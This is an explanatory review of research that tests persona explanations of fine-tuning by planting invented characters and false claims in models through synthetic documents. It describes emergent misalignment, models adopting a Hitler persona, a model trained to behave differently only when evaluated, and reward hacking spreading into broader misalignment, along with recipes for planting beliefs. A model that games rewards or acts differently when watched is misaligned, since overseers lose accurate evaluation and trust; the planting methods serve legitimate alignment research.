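# Testing persona explanations of fine-tuning with characters planted in training documents

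## Why researchers plant a character before they fine-tune

Persona explanations hold that a chat model behaves like a character it learned to simulate. Researchers often turn to this kind of explanation when training has strange side effects, but usually only after seeing those effects, which makes it hard to tell how good the explanation is. In a planted-character experiment, researchers test the explanation by inventing a character and training a model on documents that describe it. They then check whether a prompt or further training makes the model act like that character, including in ways that the prompt or training didn't address.

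Chat models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result, a base model, can continue almost any document. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model until the Assistant gives the replies they want. The Assistant is the character whose replies a chat model produces by default. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training relies on it heavily, and anyone with access to a finished model can do more of it.

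### The persona selection model

To continue a novel or an online argument well, a base model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe. Researchers call these simulated people personas, or characters. A persona account explains a model's behaviour as that of a character it learned to simulate during pretraining. The idea is several years old, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named it and set out the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model* (PSM), a post on the AI company Anthropic's research blog. According to PSM, pretraining teaches a model many characters (real people, fictional people, robots from science fiction), and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.

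The formal statement in *The persona selection model* is about probabilities. After pretraining there are many open hypotheses about who the Assistant is: it might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y. Hypotheses that predicted y in response to x gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it. As Bayes' rule, for a candidate character c:

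P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the character was beforehand. The second is how likely that character would be to give output y to input x. As a working rule, training on this pair should move the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give y in response to x. For example, a model fine-tuned on examples that use archaic names for birds can go on to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. The rule predicts this because people who used those names mostly lived then.

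Bayes' rule is an approximation here. Marks and colleagues discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is exactly this kind of updating, and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a chat model does, that it is one coherent character in every context, or that the model always simulates it well. These qualifications are sensible, but they also give the account several ways to accommodate a result that doesn't seem to fit it.

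### Emergent misalignment and the choice of label

The best-known case for persona accounts is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also produced it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects.

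Several kinds of character could write insecure code for someone who asked for help. PSM's proponents suggest a malicious person, a saboteur, or someone who is being sarcastic, and a careless programmer fits as well. These characters would all produce the training examples but would behave differently in other situations. A malicious character should express a wish to do harm and a sarcastic one should give absurd advice, while a careless programmer might behave well outside of coding.

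A critic raised this objection in the comments under *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong. The critic argued that most insecure code in the wild comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if emergent misalignment had never appeared and the model had stayed friendly after the training, that would have looked like a success for PSM too. The critic wanted surprising predictions made in advance. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look nothing like honest mistakes. By the author's estimate, about a sixth of them insert, unasked, a command that opens a file to every user of the computer. The author added that base rates don't matter when the model is compared with itself before fine-tuning, and that PSM needs only a rise in malicious behaviour.

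The before-and-after comparison in the reply does address the critic's point about P(c), how common careless programmers are in the world. But the author also granted that the same training should raise the weight of "bad engineer", so the rule predicts a rise in both malice and incompetence without giving the proportions. Nobody can look up P(y | x, c) for "a malicious person" as a language model represents one, so analysts rely on their own sense of what such a person would do. The bird names leave much less room for that kind of judgment, as the critic conceded.

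Looking inside the model narrows the choice somewhat. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and trained it on activity from pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the bad fine-tuning, then boosted or suppressed each one to find which controlled the misbehaviour. They then interpreted the ten with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm. This is evidence that fine-tuning draws on something from pretraining. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. But the features were named only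 after they had been selected, and they matched the models' behaviour only loosely. Training on insecure code produced more talk of control and privacy violations, training on bad advice produced more harmful advice, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

Researchers can predict fairly well how far a trained trait will spread without settling which character the model has taken on. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and measured the same trait in other subjects. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate outside the training subject rose almost linearly with the rate inside it. The fit was close (R² of at least 0.9) for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison, although forecasts for a model left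 out of the fitting were weaker for unsafe advice, with a median R² of 0.67. However, the study graded replies only on whether they showed the trained trait, so a malicious adviser and a careless one could get the same score.

### What planting changes

When experimenters plant a character, they choose its traits and write them into training documents. They know the candidate characters and what each would do, so they can record the expected result before running the selecting prompt or training, and others can see whether the prediction fails. They also gain some control over both factors in the formula. The traits in the documents affect P(y | x, c), and the number of documents about one character relative to another affects P(c). This control is partial because a model may learn the documents badly or fill in details from similar characters in its pretraining data.

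Another commenter on *The persona selection model* sketched a small experiment of this kind, with two invented AI assistants called John and Sam. It illustrates the four steps.

1. **Choose the character.** John likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. Sam also likes the beach, but prefers basketball and the art of the Dutch Golden Age. The experimenters fix these lists, and the predictions that follow from them, at this point.

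2. **Train on documents about it.** A language model writes a large number of varied texts in which John is simply part of the world: a product review, say, or a news item. Further training on such texts is synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF. If it comes after the bulk of pretraining and before chat training, the usual name is midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, generate their documents from a short description of the fact, rule or motivation they want to plant, and leave out the user-and-assistant format altogether.

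3. **Apply a selection stage.** This is the later prompt or training that is supposed to bring out one planted character. The experimenters might fine-tune the Assistant to say that it enjoys the beach. The beach is then the cue trait, the part of the character that the selection stage shows to the model. With documents about John alone, the cue points to John. With documents about both, examples about the beach are ambiguous demonstrations: they fit the two characters equally well, and whatever tips the balance must come from elsewhere, such as the number of documents about each. To select John outright, the experimenters would use football as the cue.

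4. **Test for marker traits.** A marker trait belongs to the planted character but never appears in the selection stage. Some papers call it a tracer. After the beach training, the experimenters ask the Assistant about painting and sport. Renaissance art and football would point to John. A second model, with the same beach training and no documents about John, shows how often those answers turn up anyway.

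A model that passes the last step has used facts that appear in its training documents but not in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. The comparison model matters because people who like the beach may well like football too, and a model could have learned that association before it was trained on the documents about John.

Researchers have since run experiments close to this one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different sets of documents and then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. In one demonstration, one set of documents attributed preferences among cheeses to a concern for affordability, and the other set did not. The identical fine-tuning cannot by itself explain the difference. This is stronger evidence that earlier documents shape later learning than any available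 for insecure code.

### Three kinds of subject

The planted character can be a fictional assistant, the model under its own name, or a human, and the choice affects what a positive result means.

A fictional assistant starts with no tie to the model. The standard example is Pangolin, an invented chatbot that answers in German. The selection stage must create the link between the Assistant and Pangolin, and experimenters can watch that happen. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "persona binding" for cases where ordinary post-training links the Assistant to a character planted earlier.

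Documents that describe the model under its own name link the character to the model from the start. In work that Marks and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during an evaluation. The trained model added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. A developer might do something similar to shape a real product. However, this is a weaker test of selection between characters, because the documents are directly about the Assistant and include no rival character.

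Human characters are the least like the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the training texts are short stories about people helping one another, with no AI in them, so anything the Assistant picks up from a character must come through some resemblance between the two.

### Planted characters and natural ones

An experiment with a planted character can show that a model generalizes from some of the character's traits to others. It can't establish on its own that characters from ordinary pretraining behave the same way. Whether GPT-4o generalized this way from a "toxic persona" after fine-tuning on insecure code is a separate question.

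Results from planted characters may not carry over to natural ones. A natural character builds up throughout pretraining, from countless texts by people who had no common plan, and its traits go together loosely and with exceptions. A planted character is usually added late, through documents that repeat the same short list of traits. Experimenters often make it artificial on purpose. Baines and colleagues set their main experiments in an invented world of trading ships so that associations from pretraining would not interfere. This is good practice for a clean test, but it also removes much of what a natural character consists of. The Assistant also need not match any single character. Minder and colleagues describe it as something that post-training assembles from fragments of many speakers, and a contest between two characters, John and Sam, involves little of that assembly.

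When a character is planted can affect the values a model ends up with. Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They inserted brief first-person reflections, written to express a fixed set of values, into about a tenth of the documents. One model had the reflections throughout pretraining, another had the same reflections only in the last stage, and both then received identical post-training. The early model followed the intended values more closely and ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. The late model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models that had never had the reflections. However, the late model was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These results don't carry over directly to SDF, because reflections in a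 character's own voice differ from documents about a character. They do make it risky to assume that a character planted late will have the same effects as one present throughout pretraining.

An essay by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies malicious personas in AI, defines personas loosely, as collections of correlated tendencies. It lists planted and natural cases together, including a reward-seeking character from synthetic documents and the toxic persona of emergent misalignment. In each case, training on a few traits brings out the others. The similarity is suggestive, but the natural cases rest on labels chosen after the behaviour was seen. The essay also notes that planting a character robustly appears to be rather difficult and usually takes synthetic documents or a similarly expensive method. If so, a failed experiment is ambiguous too, because the model may never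 have learned the character.

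## Choosing the characters and the traits that identify them

A planted character is only useful if researchers can recognise it after further training. That training changes a model in several ways at once, so researchers need to give the character traits that produce behaviour that would be hard to explain unless the model had taken on that particular character.

### Cue traits and marker traits

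To identify the character, the cue trait should be one that the character shows much more often than the alternatives do. The marker trait, which never appears in the selection stage, must not be closely related to the cue trait. If researchers train the Assistant to say that it loves the beach and it then says that it loves swimming, it may simply have generalized from that training rather than adopted the character.

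A good marker is also rare in ordinary output. *Story Imprinting* used traits that make no sense in context, such as talking about bees whenever someone says "don't". If the Assistant picks up a habit like that, the habit almost certainly came from the stories.

Ordinary opinions make worse markers. In another experiment from the same paper, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which a character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today, then asked it to choose between fictional charities. In the control version of the stories, neither position belonged to a particular kind of character, but the model's choice of the future-focused charity still rose from 16% to 69%. Without the control, the researchers could easily have mistaken that rise for a character's influence.

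Odd markers also have a drawback, since the spread of a habit like mentioning bees is weak evidence about how values would spread. Researchers can measure both kinds of trait, using the odd one to identify the character and more ordinary ones to see how far the character's influence goes.

### Traits that already go together

The cue and the marker should have no connection outside the documents. Otherwise, training on the cue might produce the marker even if the documents had no effect.

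Spillover of this kind is common. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to push three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, and scored them on all the others. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait. The spillover from fine-tuning partly matched how traits correlate in people, with a rank correlation of 0.32, or 0.41 for the pairs most strongly linked in people. Two traits that tend to occur together in people are therefore a poor choice for a cue and a marker.

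Avoiding those pairs isn't enough, because models also link traits that few people would guess are related. In the same study, training for cooperation made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. The models also changed in some ways regardless of which trait the researchers targeted.

Experts are not very good at spotting such links by reading the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that produced 6,575 fine-tuning datasets with side effects outside their subject. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers were right in 63% of trials when asked to pick out a behaviour that the dataset induced, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%. These figures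 probably overstate the difficulty for a typical cue and marker, because the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, but an experimenter's sense that two traits are unrelated is still weak evidence that they are.

It is safer to first train the comparison model, the one without the documents, and drop any marker that becomes more common in it. Testing with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) is a first check that takes less compute. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, spillover from system prompts predicted spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. Spillover from fine-tuning other models on the same trait was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71.

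One experiment deliberately relied on a real-world correlation between region and politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each, all asking for the Assistant's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states and the other teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, and preregistered nine questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The models had to answer each question with a number from 0 to 9.

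The prediction failed. Both models' answers differed greatly from the original's on several questions, but they shifted in similar ways and without a clear partisan tilt. For example, both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to voice opinions, which the original usually denies having, or made them less coherent, since some of their explanations were nonsense.

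Comparing the two fine-tuned models exposed the failure. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its new support for gun rights might have looked like evidence of a Southern character. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because a model could connect Southern teams with conservative views without taking on any character. With planted characters, researchers could invent both the teams and the policies, so that only the documents connected them.

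### Swapping the markers

Even invented traits may have links that nobody suspects. Researchers can counterbalance these by making two versions of the documents, with the characters' markers swapped in the second.

Suppose researchers invent two AI assistants, Tavrin and Oskel. Tavrin ends every reply with a one-sentence summary, and Oskel begins every reply by restating the question. Each also has a favourite source of examples when explaining something, which serves as its marker.

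| | Tavrin | Oskel |
|---|---|---|
| Cue trait, in both versions | Ends with a summary | Begins by restating the question |
| Marker trait, version 1 | Examples from clock repair | Examples from salt mining |
| Marker trait, version 2 | Examples from salt mining | Examples from clock repair |

The researchers train one copy of a model on version 1 and another on version 2. They then fine-tune both copies on the same examples, in which the Assistant ends its replies with a summary and never mentions clocks or salt. If the fine-tuning selects Tavrin, the first copy should start explaining things in terms of clock repair and the second in terms of salt mining.

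Now suppose that the fine-tuning has nothing to do with Tavrin, and that the model had already learned a faint connection between summaries and clocks in pretraining. Both copies had the same pretraining, so both should drift towards clocks. The same would happen if clock repair were easier to learn than salt mining. If a marker follows its character in both versions, a link the model already had between cue and marker can't be the cause.

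The researchers can repeat the experiment with Oskel's cue, which gives four models in all. This helps rule out the possibility that any fine-tuning would bring out Tavrin, perhaps because the documents about Tavrin were more memorable.

Even with counterbalancing, a document that describes Tavrin's summaries and clocks together may teach the model to connect the two habits directly. Swapping the marker between characters also swaps that connection, so the results would look the same as if the model had selected a character. Putting the habits in separate documents weakens this explanation, because the name Tavrin is then the main thing linking them.

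*Story Imprinting* used the same kind of swap in its experiments with rival pairs of story characters. The researchers also guarded against traits that a writing model might add by itself. Asked for a story about a graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model might also make the graduate rich or set the story in Boston, so they had the stories written with a blank in place of the university and filled in the name at the end. Anyone who uses a language model to write about Tavrin and Oskel faces the same problem, and could likewise have it leave blanks for the names and markers.

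### Selection as Bayesian inference

For a set D of n training examples, the persona selection model's rule gains one factor per example:

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Statisticians call the first factor, P(c), the prior.

Suppose a planted character has a prior of 1%, and each example contains a cue that is three times as likely under this character as otherwise. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by three. After four examples they are 81 to 99, which is a probability of 81/180, or 45%. After five they are 243 to 99, or about 71%.

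The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Two examples raise it only to 8%, the fourth and fifth together raise it from 21% to 71%, and after eight it is above 98%. An experimenter who stopped at two examples would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the character.

The formula also explains the advice about traits, because a cue's strength as evidence for a character depends on the ratio of its probability under that character to its probability otherwise. Ambiguous demonstrations are equally probable under the two planted characters, so they don't favor either one.

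To predict a marker's overall rate, the formula must also include how often the marker appears with and without the character. Marks and colleagues point out that training leaves a distribution over characters, so chance and context still affect which one appears in a given conversation. Suppose the character from the worked example shows its marker in 80% of replies, and the marker otherwise appears in 1%. As the character's probability rises from 1% to 71%, the marker's overall rate rises from about 2% to 57%. If the marker otherwise appeared in 60% of replies, the same increase in the character's probability would raise the overall rate only from 60% to 74%, a change that ordinary side effects of training could easily produce.

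This arithmetic relies on several assumptions:

- The examples count as independent evidence once the character is fixed. Ten near-copies of one example would therefore count ten times.
- "Otherwise" has a fixed meaning. In reality it covers many other characters, and their mixture changes as the evidence rules some of them out.
- The probabilities are the model's own. Experimenters can write that Tavrin always ends with a summary, but the model may have learned only that Tavrin often does.
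- Training works like Bayesian updating, which is at best approximately true.

There is some direct evidence about the first assumption, from prompts rather than training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with up to 128 answers that a particular persona would give, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered in the same way. They worked with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

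log odds after the examples = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much better the persona predicts the examples than the alternative does. Converting the sum back into a probability gives the S-shaped curve of the worked example, and the model's behaviour followed such a curve. The fitted equation predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. To get this fit, however, Bigelow and colleagues had to let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Later examples therefore add less evidence than earlier ones, so the constant factor of three is too simple.

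### Weird generalization: a known character that nobody planted

The closest experiments with natural characters are in Betley and colleagues' December 2025 work on "weird generalization". They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about someone's life. One answer gives the birthplace as Austria, near the German border, and others cover favourite music, daily habits and the like. Each fact is harmless and true of many people, but together they fit Hitler. Fine-tuning on them could make a model adopt his persona and change its answers on ethics and everyday life.

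The formula offers a natural explanation for this. No single fact raises Hitler's probability much relative to other Austrians of his time, but multiplying all the factors together makes almost everyone else improbable by comparison.

The experiment with archaic bird names comes from the same work. Its target is an era, which is less definite than a person, but the number of US states is still a good marker because it has no obvious link to birds except through the date. In another experiment, a model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. This result is hard to explain as a simple spread of the trained behaviour, since the training examples showed the opposite.

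The Hitler experiment is much easier to interpret than the insecure-code experiment because the researchers knew from the start whom the facts described. But they could not choose Hitler's traits, swap them with someone else's, or set the prior probability of his persona. His birthplace, beliefs and crimes all come from the same history and appear together many times in models' training data.

In a 2026 follow-up, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put the same kind of facts in a prompt, with no fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after 5 to 10 facts, and the rate at which it did so passed 50% at about six.

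To measure identity, Berczi and colleagues asked five questions, including the model's name, its mother's name and its year of birth. They measured alignment, meaning how far the model's answers fit human values, with another five questions on subjects such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. The alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on these five questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. The identity questions are the more specific markers, because many unpleasant characters would lower an alignment score, although the one about the town of birth is rather close to a cue.

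The switch at six facts fits the S-shaped curve but doesn't determine the prior. In the simple version of the formula, the halfway point would fall at six facts with a prior of 1% if each fact were about 2.2 times likelier under Hitler than otherwise, or with a prior of one in a million if each were ten times likelier. With a planted character, researchers can change how many documents describe it while keeping the cues the same, and see whether the switch moves.

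The follow-up also included a swap. The researchers first mixed facts about Hitler, enclosed in special tags, with untagged answers typical of an AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, and mostly gave ordinary answers to untagged ones. When they put the tags on the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed. So the effect depended on which answers had the tags, not on a prior association between tags and Hitler.

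Berczi and colleagues propose that prompting and fine-tuning both add to the same log odds. Two of their results fit poorly with a simple version of that idea. First, putting up to 90 examples of archaic bird names in a prompt produced essentially no change of character, although fine-tuning on such names does. They suggest that prompting needs a coherent character that is widely represented in pretraining data. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning works with the same names. Second, early findings indicate that a prompted model is sometimes aware that it is imitating someone, so some of the effect may be role-play.

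The second result concerns repetition. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, the model identified as him 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. Putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after the second pass, but only 14% after the fifth. Under strict Bayesian updating, rereading the same facts should change nothing, because they are not new evidence. In fine-tuning, the number of passes evidently matters too. Two planted characters therefore need the same number of passes and examples before a difference between them means much.

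## Writing the documents and checking that the model has learned the character

After choosing a character's traits, researchers have to teach a model about the character without training it to act like the character, usually through synthetic document fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by planting 24 false claims in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim at a time. The claims concerned things like the right oven temperature for a cake, so the results apply to characters only by analogy. Still, a planted character is largely a set of claims about one name, and researchers plant it in much the same way.

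### From a description to a set of documents

The first step is to write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description gives background, reasons and consequences as well as the claim, because changing one fact raises questions about others, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse-cube law. For Tavrin, the invented assistant that ends its replies with a summary, the description might cover who built it, why they wanted summaries and what users think of them.

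A language model then divides the description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document, such as news articles or textbook chapters, then lists ideas for documents of each type, and finally writes the documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type to plant a behaviour in Qwen3.5-27B. It generated between one and ten documents from each of the resulting 33,000 ideas.

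Working fact by fact also makes it easier to put Tavrin's cue and marker in separate documents. If the writing model's prompt contains the whole description, a document may still mention both, so experimenters should include only the part needed for each document, or filter the documents afterwards.

All these layers are meant to make the documents varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced paraphrases of the description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but a large difference when they asked about the claim's indirect consequences. The Pangolin experiments had already shown that a model needs to be trained on many wordings of a description.

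It is hard to make synthetic documents varied. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report finding the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. Repetition like this could accidentally plant a second character alongside the intended one. To address this, the researchers gave the writing model a list of things to avoid and a supply of randomly generated names. They also recommend generating about five documents first, reading them, and correcting the description before generating the rest.

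Slocum and colleagues had a language model criticise and revise each document. To see which revisions mattered, they started with poor documents, some of which still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with the description and state the claim more directly strengthened belief considerably, while making them more realistic had much less effect. One round of revision helped, but a second did not help further.

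The apparent authority of a source mattered little. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or fictional ones, or removed them, and found no difference in belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Negative statements are riskier because models can fail to learn the negations in their training documents (Mayne and colleagues, 2026, cited by Baines and colleagues). If Oskel is supposed to differ from Tavrin by not ending replies with a summary, it is safer to describe how Oskel's replies do end.

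### Training on the documents

Published recipes differ in most of their settings:

| | Starting model | Weights trained | Planted text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Chat model | Adapter, rank 64 | 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens | Equal number of web pages |
| *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* | Chat models | Adapter, rank 32 | 9,600 documents, about 20.5 million tokens | None in some experiments |
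| Baines and colleagues | Base models | All | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | Equal number of tokens |

Starting from a base model is closer to the persona selection model, in which the characters exist before post-training picks one. But the researchers must then do the post-training themselves, and it may select or weaken the character before the intended selection stage begins. A chat model takes less work and already has an Assistant, but training it on documents that lack the user-and-assistant format can damage its chat behaviour. Baines and colleagues also tried a compromise they call grafting. They trained a base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the public chat version of the same model.

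An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to an existing weight matrix W. Leaving out a scaling constant:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 1 million. Slocum and colleagues found that rank 64 was enough to plant beliefs firmly, and that even rank 1 worked well if the model went through the documents ten times instead of once. Training every weight is more like ordinary pretraining, but it evidently isn't necessary for planting a claim.

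In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models began to believe claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Additional documents continued to strengthen belief in implausible claims. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims, but belief in one very implausible claim was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. The Apollo researchers often got their best results from three passes over a smaller set.

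The ordinary text reminds the model of what it learned in pretraining and discourages it from bringing up the planted material everywhere. As a further safeguard, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document. The model reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it, so it doesn't learn to write the tag itself. It does learn that this sort of content follows the tag, which makes the content less likely to appear when the tag is absent.

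The Apollo researchers had the opposite problem. Their models could answer questions about the planted facts but didn't use them in the tests that mattered, so the researchers dropped the tag and sometimes the ordinary text too. They also had some success with documents set in situations closer to the test. Pasting the test prompts in front of the documents worked best, but some models then began to write like pretraining documents and became much worse at chat.

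A planted character should stay in the background until the selection stage, so the tag and the ordinary text are the better starting point. Pasting in the test prompts would defeat this purpose by linking the marker directly to the test. The tag could make the character too hard to bring out, and the selection stage may then fail for that reason alone, so it is worth repeating the experiment without the tag after a negative result.

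### How deeply a model holds a planted claim

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call "belief depth". They say a model believes a planted claim when it treats the claim much as it treats things it learned in pretraining, and they test this in three ways.

The tests of generality check whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In the tests of robustness, researchers challenge the claim. They tell the model that someone has just trained it on something false and ask what it really thinks, or have another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third kind of test examines the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from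 false ones.

Most claims planted with documents did well on all three. A false claim in a system prompt influenced the model's answers, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Beliefs planted with documents also survived longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, and this made almost no difference.

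The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Such claims conflict with much of what the model learned in pretraining, and the documents don't remove that knowledge. Slocum and colleagues could predict a claim's success fairly well (r² near 0.6 on most measures) from the probability the model gave it before training on the documents.

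Invented characters have an advantage here because nothing in the pretraining data contradicts the claim that Tavrin likes clock repair. The same is true of claims about events after the model's training data ends, which Slocum and colleagues found were the hardest to tell from real knowledge. They trained a stricter probe to distinguish planted falsehoods from both ordinary truths and planted truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims the probe caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probe may have relied on traces of those.

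Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a different internal measure. Their "Jacobian lens" translates activity in a network's middle layers into words, and they count how often words like "false" and "mistaken" appear while the model is writing. In Qwen3-8B, these words were rare when the model dealt with the false claim it had been trained on but common when it dealt with an untrained one, so the training had not simply switched off the model's ability to detect falsehoods.

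None of these measures directly shows how a planted belief will affect later training, which a selection stage depends on. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this effect. Learning to reward hack, which means earning the training reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing the task, is known to have a side effect: the model can become misaligned in other ways too. A prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable largely prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

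The model passed the belief tests. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

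Jose and Stastny suggest that documents are good at creating new associations but bad at breaking old ones, and that the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour. In a second experiment, they planted a link between reward hacking and particular ethical stances that had no prior association with it, and the models adopted those stances after learning to hack. This is encouraging for planted characters, provided their traits are new. If a character is defined by a trait with strong existing associations, such as cheating, a model could pass every test of belief and still carry those associations into later training.

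### Describing a behaviour without showing it

Suppose one of the documents about Tavrin is a product review that quotes a full conversation, and Tavrin's reply ends with a summary and takes its example from clock repair. A model that learns to predict the review also practices writing such replies. When the Assistant later learns to end with summaries, it may also start taking examples from clock repair simply because the model has seen both in the same replies, regardless of whose name was on them.

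To avoid this, documents should describe the habit without demonstrating it. For instance, a reviewer can complain that every answer from Tavrin ends by repeating itself. Models that write these documents tend to add examples, so someone has to check for sample conversations, by hand or with a second model. Formatting habits are especially easy to demonstrate by accident. Oskel begins its answers by restating the question, and a page of frequently asked questions may do the same throughout, even if it never mentions Oskel.

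Description alone can change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues describe preliminary experiments with documents that discussed the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The trained model reward hacked either more or less often, depending on the documents. But part of an apparent effect of description can come from demonstrations, as Baines and colleagues found when they removed some demonstrations from their own documents.

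Some companies let outsiders fine-tune their models only on conversations. Slocum and colleagues therefore planted claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models using invented chats in which the Assistant stated the claims as fact. The same method can work for a planted character if the Assistant talks about Tavrin in its own usual style. The experimenters would have to make sure that none of the Assistant's replies ended with a summary.

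### Checking for recall without imitation

Before the selection stage, experimenters need to know that the model has learned about the character and that the Assistant does not yet behave like that character. Otherwise they can't interpret a failure, or credit a success to the selection stage.

To check recall, researchers can ask the model what Tavrin is and how its replies end, using wording the documents don't use. They should also ask which assistant ends its replies with a summary. In the selection stage, the model will see a habit and have to connect it with Tavrin itself, so a model that can only recall the habit from the name may not be ready. If there are two planted characters, recall should be about equally good for both, or the selection stage may favour the one the model knows better.

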